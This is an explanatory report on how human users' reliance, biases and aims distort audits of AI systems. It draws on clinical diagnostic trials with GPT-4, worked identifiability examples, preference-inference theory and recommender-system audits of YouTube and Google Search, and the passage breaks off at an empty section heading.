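# Auditing human-AI teams: how users' aims and human bias distort the results

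## What is being audited when a person is part of the system?

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of whether the system has a stated property, such as accuracy, fairness or safety. In the simplest kind, the auditor gives a model test cases and checks its answers. In practice, though, many systems produce output that a person uses to make a decision. A doctor reads the model's suggestion before making a diagnosis, for example, and a judge looks at a risk score before deciding. A person and an AI system that together produce a decision or piece of work form a human-AI team, in which the person usually makes the final decision. The auditor often receives the team's work, in which the model's contribution is hard to identify.

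Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, that illustrates the problem well. They gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half the physicians could use GPT-4, a large language model (software that generates text in reply to written prompts), alongside their usual references, and the other half had only the references. For each case, physicians wrote down three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The researchers also gave the same cases to GPT-4 with no physician involved. GPT-4 is now an old model and its scores are out of date, but the trial's design is still useful.

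An auditor could measure four things here. Human-alone performance, how well the person does the task without the model, had a median score of 74%. Team performance, how well the person does it with the model, was 76%, and model-alone performance, with no user, was 92%. The fourth is the auditor's own report, which is easy to forget because it seems like the measuring tool rather than something to measure. Each percentage is a grader's judgment, and the graders did not fully agree. Their weighted kappa was 0.66, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

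An auditor who compared only the two groups of physicians would estimate that GPT-4 added 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. An auditor who ran only the model would report, also accurately, that it beat physicians who used conventional references by 16 points (interval 2 to 30).

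Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases in a later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to produce its own analysis of the case, compare it with the physician's, and criticise both. Some physicians saw the model's opinion before forming their own, while others answered first and then revised.

| Quantity | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (means, unless marked) |
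|---|---|---|
| Human-alone | 74% | 75% |
| Team | 76% | 85% with the model first, 82% with the physician first |
| Model-alone | 92% | 87% (median 89.5%) |
| Agreement between graders | weighted kappa 0.66 | intraclass correlation 0.91 |

The scores for physicians alone and for the model alone barely changed between the trials, while the team score rose by several points. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow, which is plausible, but their physicians also had more experience with such models than the earlier group, and nobody randomized physicians between the two trials. Whatever the cause, a team score applies to a particular arrangement of people and software, and it can change while the model's ability stays about the same.

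Even the model-alone score depends on people's choices. GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that Goh and colleagues had refined over several attempts, on cases that clinicians had selected and summarized. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the later trial, describes another such choice. The system proposed seven unranked next steps where physicians gave three, and for scoring, the researchers assumed that its first three were its best.

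### From the user's question to the auditor's finding

A finding about a model depends in turn on the user's input, the model's output, the user's decision, the recorded outcome and the auditor's judgment. A person can alter the evidence at every step.

A user's input can change a model's output a great deal. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model saw a case alone, then with an expert's notes, then with notes from a simulated clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. Expert notes made the models include the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because the expert's list contained the answer and the models repeated it. Misleading notes lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, but the effect varied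 widely. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall at its high reasoning setting. An auditor reviewing bad answers from GPT-4o may therefore be seeing, in part, the effect of bad notes.

Everett and colleagues found a similar effect with live physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, they checked how often the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. The figure was 3% when the model had not seen the physician's answer and 48% when it had, even though the model was explicitly told to do its own analysis first. The comparison is small and post hoc, but it gives reason to doubt that agreement between a doctor and a model reflects two independent opinions.

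Next the user decides what to do with the output. Reliance is the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own first judgment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured something similar called adherence, the share of cases in which the physician's final diagnosis matched the model's. They gave radiologists GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five or a step-by-step explanation. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it were wrong, radiologists with the ranked list matched the model's top answer 80% of the time, against about 30% for the other two formats. This large gap rests on few cases, because GPT-4's accuracy across the 20 cases implies between four and seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the formats did not all have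 the same cases wrong.

Adherence also includes mistakes the radiologist would have made unaided. To observe reliance, the researcher has to record the person's first judgment, before they see the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues did this with the physicians who answered before seeing the model's opinion. After they saw it, those physicians' scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

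People can rely on an AI too much or too little. Automation bias means following an AI's output when evidence available to the person shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means discounting an AI's output more than its record justifies, often after seeing it err. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people may then turn to human advisers even where the AI usually does better. An auditor can't identify either bias from a single decision. For example, *Human-Centered Design to Address Biases in Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Clayton and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who ignores a correct warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the patient seems to have no symptoms. To judge whether this is algorithm aversion, an auditor needs to know how often the system's earlier warnings were right.

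Someone then records the outcome. In a trial, the outcome is whatever the physician typed within the hour, and Everett and colleagues excluded 38 unfinished cases from their analysis. In a hospital, it is what staff enter in the patient's chart. Chen and colleagues note that clinicians do not always record everything relevant, that charts may contain more information about patients who receive more intensive care, and that a model's predictions can influence what data staff collect later. If the clinician who dismisses the sepsis warning orders no test, and the patient recovers with antibiotics prescribed for something else, the warning appears in the chart as a false alarm. The same warning would have been recorded as a success if the clinician had believed it and ordered the test.

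The last influence on the result is the auditor's judgment. In the later diagnostic trial, only the final diagnosis had a correct answer fixed in advance; the graders' expert opinion was the standard for everything else. Graders who differed by more than two points on the 19-point scale met and reconciled their scores. Reconciling makes scores more alike, but auditors cannot tell from the scores whether it also makes them more accurate.

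### Intent, bias and noise

Intent is what a user or auditor is trying to achieve, and it shapes what they ask, accept and report. A physician who has settled on lupus and wants support for it might ask GPT-4 whether the findings fit lupus. A colleague who is afraid of missing something might paste in the whole case and ask what else it could be. Both transcripts would involve the same model and patient, but they would record different tests. Intent can lead to error, but neither physician has made an error just by having a particular aim.

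Bias in judgment is error that leans consistently in one direction. A grader who marks every answer too generously is biased, and so is a physician who habitually underrates the model. The review *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* likewise treats biases as systematic mechanisms and not merely individual errors. This report uses "disparity" for unfairness between groups of people, which is different from bias because the generous grader may be equally generous to everyone.

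Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether by different people or by one person at different times. If two graders score the same answer 65% and 80%, their grading is noisy, whatever the right score is. Models vary too. For example, Everett and colleagues saw their system give different participants different diagnoses from the same case text.

Bias and noise add up in a precise way. Let *t* be the true value, let the judgments be *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *m* be their mean. Each error splits into two parts, *x*ᵢ − *t* = (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *t*). Square both sides and average over the judgments. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from a mean sum to zero, which leaves

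$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = (m - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - m)^2$$

or, in words, mean squared error = bias squared + noise squared, where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments.

Suppose an answer deserves 70%, and four graders give it 71, 71, 77 and 77. Their mean is 74, so the bias is 4. Each score is 3 points from that mean, so the noise is 3. The errors are 1, 1, 7 and 7, and their squares average 25, which is the squared bias (16) plus the squared noise (9). Averaging the scores removes the noise, but the auditor still reports 74, and adding more graders with the same bias won't bring it down to 70.

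Agreement statistics also cannot detect a bias that all the graders share. Four graders who all gave 74 would agree perfectly and all be wrong. The correlation of 0.91 in the later diagnostic trial is good evidence that its graders were consistent, but it does not show whether they shared a bias. An auditor needs a value for *t* to compute bias, and where expert opinion is itself the standard, there is no independent value to subtract.

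### Do people hide the model?

Users affect the evidence by working with the system, and auditors affect it by choosing what to probe and what counts as a failure, but one person can do both. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists ordinary users as auditors, alongside company teams, outside firms, regulators and independent researchers, because users report the failures they run into. Goh and colleagues were both users and examiners of GPT-4 when they wrote the prompt for the model-alone runs.

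The auditor's choices can decide the result. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica compared false positive rates and reported discrimination against Black defendants. The developer answered that, on the same data, the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups.

Vadlamani and colleagues argue more generally that having people in the loop, as users or as auditors, "obfuscates model behavior with human intent" and so undermines the reliability of the audit. They compare the auditor's task to problems in control theory where an observer must infer a system's true state from noisy readings, and they suggest that audits should move toward assessing the joint risk of person and model. Their position paper offers no experiment to support the claim about human involvement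 and cites only one article for it, by Chen and colleagues.

That article gives the claim thin support. It is a Viewpoint in which Chen and colleagues survey where bias can enter health-care AI, from data collection to maintenance. It contains no experiment and no argument about intent in audits. It does support the weaker idea that people introduce bias at many stages. Annotators, for instance, may label records according to their personal beliefs. In the passage nearest to the claim, Chen and colleagues write that software for auditing bias cannot detect biases that arise from practitioners using the AI system. That is close to the reverse of what Vadlamani and colleagues need, since they claim that the person makes the model harder to assess. Chen and colleagues also recommend involving more people, including patients, nurses and ethicists, while admitting that human input can itself be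 biased.

The claim may be true despite its weak citation, and the diagnostic trials are better evidence for part of it. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using a model scored 76%, which concealed the model's score of 92% alone. Human input can also make a model look better than it is. In simulations by Lopez and colleagues, expert notes raised the score of one version of Qwen3, an open-source model, by 44.2 points. But Goh and colleagues found the gap in their trial by running the model without physicians, so human involvement does not hide a model's performance from an auditor who can also test it alone. The word "intent" is harder to defend on this evidence, because the studies varied what physicians saw or what notes a model received, but not what the physicians were trying to achieve.

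## Why can't team results alone reveal how good the model is?

Goh and colleagues could run GPT-4 without any physicians, but an auditor often can't test a model on its own. For example, a hospital might use a diagnostic tool that works only inside its records system, and keep only its doctors' final decisions. The auditor then has a figure for the team's performance, and perhaps one for human-alone performance from before the tool arrived, but none for the model alone. For a decision with two possible answers, the auditor can easily calculate how much can be inferred about the model from those two figures.

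Let *h* be the probability that the person's first judgment is right, *m* the probability that the model's recommendation is right, and *r* the person's reliance on the model when the two differ. Assume that people keep an answer when the model agrees with it, that their errors are independent of the model's, and that *r* is the same whether the model is right or wrong. The team can then be right in three ways:

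- Both are right, with probability *hm*.
- Only the person is right, and keeps their answer, with probability *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*).
- Only the model is right, and the person switches, with probability (1 − *h*)*mr*.

These add up to team accuracy, *A*:

$$A = hm + h(1-m)(1-r) + (1-h)mr = h + r(m-h)$$

So team accuracy starts at the person's own accuracy and moves a fraction *r* of the way towards the model's. (The formula holds even without independent errors. However much the errors overlap, the share of cases where only the model is right, minus the share where only the person is right, is always *m* − *h*.)

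Suppose the doctors at two hospitals are each right 70% of the time alone. The first hospital has a 90% accurate model, which its doctors follow half the time, so the team's accuracy is 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 80%. The second has an 80% accurate model, which its doctors always follow, so its team is also 80% accurate. An auditor who knows only the team's accuracy (*A*) and the doctors' accuracy alone (*h*) can work out that *r*(*m* − *h*) = 0.10, where *r* is how often the doctors follow the model and *m* is the model's accuracy. Any model accuracy from 80% to 100% fits that equation.

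A quantity is identified when the available data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Team results don't identify *m* here, though they do give a lower limit. More cases would make the 0.10 more precise without narrowing the range of possible values for *m*. If the team had scored 70%, there would be no lower limit either, because doctors who ignored the model would score 70% with any model.

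### When people follow good advice more than bad

The assumption of a single reliance rate is unrealistic, since people can sometimes tell when a model is wrong. Let *r*₁ be the probability that the person switches when only the model is right, and *r*₀ the probability that they switch when only they are right. With independent errors, which the formula now does need,

$$A = h + r_1\,m(1-h) - r_0\,(1-m)h$$

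The second term is the gain from good advice and the third is the loss from bad advice. With *h* still at 70%, all of these combinations give the same result:

| Model accuracy | Switches when only the model is right | Switches when only the person is right | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 80% |

In the last row, the model is no better than a coin toss. It still helps, because each disagreement makes the doctors look again, and they are usually right the second time. The improvement is due to the doctors, and a random reminder to double-check might have worked as well. If the two rates can differ, a team score of 80% is consistent with any model accuracy from 33% to 100%.

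Real reliance rates do differ in this way. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compiled counts from seven studies in which clinicians judged a case, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In a study of knee MRI scans with a simulated AI, radiologists switched in 46 of the 284 decisions where only the AI was right (16%) and in 21 of the 223 where only they were right (9%). Endoscopists diagnosing colorectal lesions with a real AI tool switched much more often, in 827 of the 1,078 decisions where only the AI was right (77%) and in 540 of the 1,494 where only they were right (36%).

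The MRI system was more accurate than the radiologists (80% against 76%), but the radiologists' accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point with its help. Endoscopists improved by about 3 points with the colorectal system, which was less accurate than they were (73% against 77%). An auditor who judged the two systems by how much their teams improved would prefer the colorectal system, even though it was worse than its users.

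The other two assumptions also fail in the colorectal data. The endoscopist and the AI were both wrong at first in 1,371 decisions, about twice as many as we would expect if their errors were unrelated, presumably because some lesions are hard for both. In 418 decisions, endoscopists abandoned an answer that the AI had agreed with. Those changes did more good than harm and account for about a fifth of the team's net gain. An auditor can allow for both effects with counts this detailed, but Campagner and colleagues had them only because the original researchers recorded the first judgment, the advice, the final decision and the truth.

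### What does a log of recommendations settle?

If the hospital logs its tool's recommendations and later learns the right answers, the auditor can find *m* for the logged cases by counting how often the tool was right, whatever the doctors did with the advice. If the hospital also logs the doctors' first judgments, the auditor can calculate both reliance rates. This solves the problem of the two hospitals for the logged cases, but the results may not apply to other cases, since doctors may open the tool only when a case puzzles them.

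An auditor can learn less from a chatbot's log than from the log of a model that reads scans, because a scan is the same whoever orders it, whereas a chatbot's input is whatever the user writes. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly when experienced doctors ask, because they mention the important findings, and 60% when new doctors ask. The log will show 84% accuracy at a hospital where experienced doctors ask 80% of the questions, and 66% at one where they ask 20%. An auditor who compared the logs could easily conclude that the second hospital had bought a worse model. This is confounding, the mixing of two causes so that the effect of one (here, the doctors' experience) is mistaken for the effect of the other (the model's quality).

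*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) sets out assumptions under which an analyst could infer cause and effect from logged prompts, responses and ratings. One is that no unrecorded factor influences both what users see and how they rate it. Another is that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of occurring. The paper warns that users who rate one kind of response may differ systematically from users who rate another. An analyst can deal with this by comparing similar users, as long as the log records how users differ. A hospital might well record a doctor's years of experience but is unlikely to record whether the doctor wanted a second opinion or just support for a diagnosis they had already made. And if no experienced doctor at the second hospital ever used the chatbot, its log has no cases to compare with those of experienced doctors at the first.

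The auditor could instead replay the logged questions to another model. This works for a single question, but in a longer conversation the user's second message depends on the first answer, and the user might have replied differently to the other model. Randomly assigning users to models avoids this problem.

To judge whether an answer is right, the auditor also has to decide what the user wanted. If a doctor asks whether a patient's findings fit lupus, a list of the findings that fit answers the question well but may not help much with the diagnosis.

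### Can behaviour show what a person wants?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone can't reveal what they want. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees π and tries to work out *p* and *R*.

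For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that always outputs π, whatever the reward, will do. More data would not help, because the result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Take a doctor who ignores a tool's sepsis warnings unless the patient has a fever. The natural explanation is that she wants to catch sepsis and underrates the warnings. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three others that fit any behaviour equally well:

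- She wants nothing at all, and behaves this way regardless of any goal.
- She wants exactly what she does, which is to ignore warnings without a fever and act on warnings with one, and she always gets what she wants.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the action she wants least.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program for the natural explanation can also produce the doctor's behaviour, π, by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn π into any of the absurd explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the natural one. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few more characters. The explanation that the doctor wants to catch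 sepsis is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the doctor wants to miss it and has the opposite failings.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and suggest that the natural explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each setting. This is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments, such as that people in different cultures consider different things rational. The proofs also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the natural explanation is the shortest.

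The paper gives a less absurd example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger, and she calls. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want to win the money and be judging by the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his confidence.

Audits can run into the same ambiguity. The doctor who ignores warnings may want to catch sepsis but underrate the tool, which would be algorithm aversion. Or she may rate the tool correctly but care more about avoiding unnecessary antibiotics. An auditor who calls her decision an error has assumed the first explanation. The auditor can still measure the tool's accuracy from a log of recommendations and correct diagnoses without knowing what the doctor wanted. The theorem matters when an auditor tries to explain why people rely on a model, or to score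 answers whose quality depends on the user's aim.

A newer result involves the quality of the system directly. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose the options are two chatbots that help 75% and 50% of the time, and the user fails to notice a fifth of the occasions when either one helps. To this user they seem to help 60% and 40% of the time. An unbiased user whose chatbots really do help 60% and 40% of the time would have the same experiences, and would make each sequence of choices with the same probability. (The proof assumes that both users start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way.)

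An observer who sees only the choices can never tell these users apart. If the observer starts 50% confident that the user is biased, they will still be 50% confident after any number of choices. In simulations with up to 800 choices, statistical classifiers did no better than chance, while an observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the users apart. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states more generally that if two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

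### What can an auditor add?

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set.

The usual assumption is that people are roughly rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning for inferring preferences from choices. The economists' models typically assume that people maximize their expected reward, apart from random variation, and often treat how much people discount the future as already known. These assumptions make the problem solvable, but if they are wrong, the inferred preferences can be badly wrong too. *On the Feasibility of Learning,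 Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumed the student was rational might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

A person's bias can even help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one they prefer.

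Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead of assuming it. They simulated agents with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, moving around a grid with rewards on some squares. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers used it to infer what the agents wanted. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version they also told the network the agents' true goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In another they gave it no goals, but first trained it to imitate a perfectly rational agent. They then measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals:

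| Method | Share of maximum reward (average) |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is rational with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting from a rational agent | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias, with neither | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but data alone was almost useless (last row), as the theorem would suggest. Using a neural network also reduced performance. For agents who really were rational, an exact calculation recovered 98.1%, about 11 points more than the learned models. The experiment had no human participants, and people's biases may be messier.

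An auditor could apply the version with known goals by assigning the goal. For example, the auditor could give doctors cases with established diagnoses, ask them for the correct diagnosis, and pay them for accuracy. The auditor could then treat wrong answers as errors and use them to fit a model of each doctor's reliance before examining their ordinary work. This is probably the most useful of the replies, but it requires doctors to adopt the assigned goal, and some may mostly want to finish early. They also have to make the same kinds of error in ordinary work. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

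An auditor can also ask users what they want, or intervene and see how they react. Biechy and colleagues simulated an observer who makes one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user stops choosing it, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps choosing it. Sixteen forced failures were enough to tell the two apart reliably. But the same test can't detect the user who overlooks a fifth of the successes, because that user sees failures as accurately as an unbiased one. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive with real users.

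### The audit as a problem of partial observation

Vadlamani and colleagues do not write out a model for their comparison with control theory. A partial-observation model has a hidden state, which here is whether the system complies with some rule. It has an observation model, which gives the probability of each possible observation in each state. And it has a belief update, in which the observer revises the probability of each state after each observation. If *b*(*s*) is the auditor's belief in state *s* and *o* is the observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

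$$b'(s) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\,b(s')}$$

If the state can change between observations, for instance because the developer updates the model, the auditor first adjusts *b* for the probability that it has changed.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is non-compliant and checks whether one user has complained. The user has a 30% chance of complaining if the system is non-compliant and a 5% chance if it is compliant. Among 1,000 such systems, 100 would be non-compliant and produce 30 complaints, and 900 would be compliant and produce 45. A complaint therefore raises the probability of non-compliance to 30/75, or 40%.

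Now suppose the users trust the system, and complain only 8% of the time when it is non-compliant. The 100 non-compliant systems produce 8 complaints and the compliant ones still produce 45, so the probability that a system with a complaint is non-compliant is 8/53, or about 15%. Only the auditor's assumption about the users has changed. A second, independent complaint would raise the probability to 80% in the first case and 22% in this one. Silence from the trusting users lowers it only from 10% to 9.7%.

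If the auditor doesn't know what the users are like, the complaint rate alone again can't show whether the system is compliant. A steady rate of 8% over many months could come from a non-compliant system with trusting users or from a compliant system with fussy users, who complain 8% of the time instead of 5%. A longer log would make the estimate of the rate more precise but wouldn't help the auditor decide between these explanations.

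The comparison with control theory is weakest here because an engineer can test a thermometer in water of known temperature and expect it to behave the same way tomorrow, but users' readiness to complain depends on what they want and expect, and can change as they use the system. Biechy and colleagues show how confirmation bias might cause such a change. Some of their simulated users discounted bad results so heavily that they stayed with an inferior option forever, and by the 1,000th choice the biased users had lost on average 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones. If real users behave at all like this, complaint rates measured at launch could be out of date a year later. An auditor who still relied on them would conclude that the model was following the rule when users had only come to trust it. To check, the auditor could show consenting users some outputs already known to break the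 rule and count how many complain.

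## How do users' aims change what an audit finds?

Users decide what to ask as well as what to complain about. Suppose an auditor compares two chatbots by how often each breaks its rules in everyday use. Most requests are ordinary, but some come from adversarial users, who are trying to make the chatbot break its rules. One of the chatbots, Model A, is better known and attracts more adversarial users.

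| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on ordinary requests | 1% | 2% |
| Failures on adversarial requests | 20% | 30% |
| Adversarial share of requests | 20% | 5% |
| Failures in the whole log | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Failures if 10% of requests were adversarial | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Model A fails less often on both kinds of request, yet its log shows more failures. If *a* is the adversarial share, and *f*ₒ and *f*ₐ are the failure rates on ordinary and adversarial requests, the overall rate is

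$$F = (1-a)f_o + a f_a$$

This gives 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% = 4.8% for A and 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4% for B. Intent is a confounder here because it is linked both to which model a person uses and to how likely that model is to fail.

The auditor can correct for this by reweighting, that is, by averaging each model's two failure rates using the same *a* for both. With *a* at 10%, A's average failure rate is 2.9% and B's is 4.8%.

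In this example A fails less often than B at any shared value of *a*, but that isn't always so. If B failed on only 10% of adversarial requests, A would fail less often when 5% of requests were adversarial (1.95% against B's 2.4%), but B would fail slightly less often at 10% (2.8% against A's 2.9%). The auditor would then have to decide which mix of users matters, and more data wouldn't settle it.

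Reweighting also depends on some assumptions:

- The auditor can tell which requests were adversarial.
- Requests of the same kind are equally hard in both logs. If A attracts skilled attackers and B attracts bored teenagers, A's 20% overstates how often B's attackers would succeed against it.
- Both logs contain enough requests of each kind.
- To predict what would happen if users switched models, the auditor must also assume that they would go on asking for the same things.

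### What would people have watched anyway?

The most developed methods for separating users' aims from a system's behaviour come from audits of recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products to show each person. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon to buy winter gloves, sees a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Analysts who counted such clicks estimated that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. But the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommender only made it quicker to find.

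One way to deal with users' aims is to replace users with automated accounts. For *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, researchers created 360 such accounts, 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right. The accounts watched videos according to a script while the researchers recorded what YouTube recommended. Because the researchers chose the script, they knew exactly what each account had done.

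Audits using accounts that blindly follow recommendations have found that these accounts get increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But studies of real people's browsing have found that their viewing of extreme videos did not increase over a session, and that they often reached those videos from other websites.

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) suggest how both findings could be true. They simulated 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Each video had a utility for each user, a number for how much that user would value it. The far-left and far-right videos had high utility for only a few users. The recommender offered 20 videos at a time, chosen from what similar users had watched.

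They needed a baseline for what a user would watch with no recommender at all. If *m*ᵢⱼ is the utility of video *j* to user *i*, the baseline share of topic *q* is

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j} m_{ij}}$$

where the lower sum covers the whole catalogue. The recommender amplifies a topic for a user if the user watches more of it than this. If left-wing videos have a baseline share of 25% and make up half of what the user watches, the recommender has amplified them.

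In one simulation, users picked at random from the recommendations, as a scripted account might. Among users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. In the other simulation, users picked videos in proportion to their utility. On average, they watched far-left and far-right videos no more than the baseline, and usually less. Most users skipped niche videos when they had the choice, and the recommender rarely offered far-left or far-right videos to users who had started with a centrist one.

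Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their model a kind of existence proof. They tested only one set of parameters and did not try to copy YouTube, so the result shows that the two findings can be reconciled but leaves open whether the model explains why they differ. The effect also has little to do with politics and could occur with any niche subject, such as their example of Japanese carpentry.

### Counterfactual bots

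Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined real viewing histories with automated accounts. They worked from the desktop browsing records of a US panel of 87,988 people, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. The experiment had four steps:

1. They took 120 consecutive videos that a real person had watched.
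2. Four logged-in accounts each played the first 60, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One account, the control, went on to play the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped imitating the person and followed a rule for 60 videos. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one played a random video from the sidebar, and one played a random video from the homepage.
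4. The researchers scored each video's partisanship by its channel, and subtracted the score of each rule-following account from the score of the control.

They call the result of the subtraction the user's preference:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{pref}} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{algorithm}}$$

If it is positive, the person watched more partisan videos than they would have by leaving the choice to YouTube.

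The researchers ran this for 125 viewing histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with far-right viewing. Histories dominated by far-right videos made up only about 1% of the original sample, so the researchers oversampled them and corrected for this by weighting. The four accounts hardly differed for centrist users, but for far-right users the control watched more partisan videos than the other three, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers.

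In a regression that accounted for viewing history, the estimated baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for a random sidebar video. For comparison, the standard deviation of the partisanship scores was 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap, so 20 of them would add about as much as the homepage baseline. A separate experiment with far-left users gave similar results.

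This is good evidence that, in early 2023, a far-right viewer who let YouTube choose would have ended up with milder videos. It is weaker evidence about what people want independently of YouTube. The control account replayed a real person's choices, some of which were presumably clicks on YouTube's recommendations, so the "preference" left after the subtraction includes any influence YouTube had already had on that person. The rule-following accounts also took what they were given, whereas a motivated viewer could pick out the one far-right video in a list of 30.

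Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so the results can't show whether earlier complaints were justified. The panel covered only desktop computers, and the accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

### Exposure and engagement in Google Search

An auditor can also record what real people are shown and what they choose. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The extension saved the search results shown on their screens (exposure). The researchers also collected the results people clicked on (follows) and all the websites they visited, whether or not they reached them through Google (engagement).

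They scored each news site from −1 (shared only by Democrats in a large Twitter sample) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure in search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows from search results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Engagement overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, but the news they chose differed more. These figures come from the preprint, which has exposure data for 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. *Nature* published the study in 2023 with slightly smaller samples (275 and 418, according to Northeastern University) and the same conclusion.

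The exposure figures still reflect both Google's behaviour and users' aims, because people type different queries. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning results than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once Robertson and colleagues adjusted for the wording of queries. Whether to make this adjustment depends on the purpose of the audit. If someone types a loaded question and gets loaded results, adjusting for wording means attributing the results to the question. An auditor who thinks a search engine should answer loaded questions with balanced results would not want to make the adjustment.

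Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, says in Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the finding "doesn't let platforms like Google off the hook". Showing people unreliable news would still be a problem even if Google showed everyone the same results.

### Do scripted accounts leave out the people who matter?

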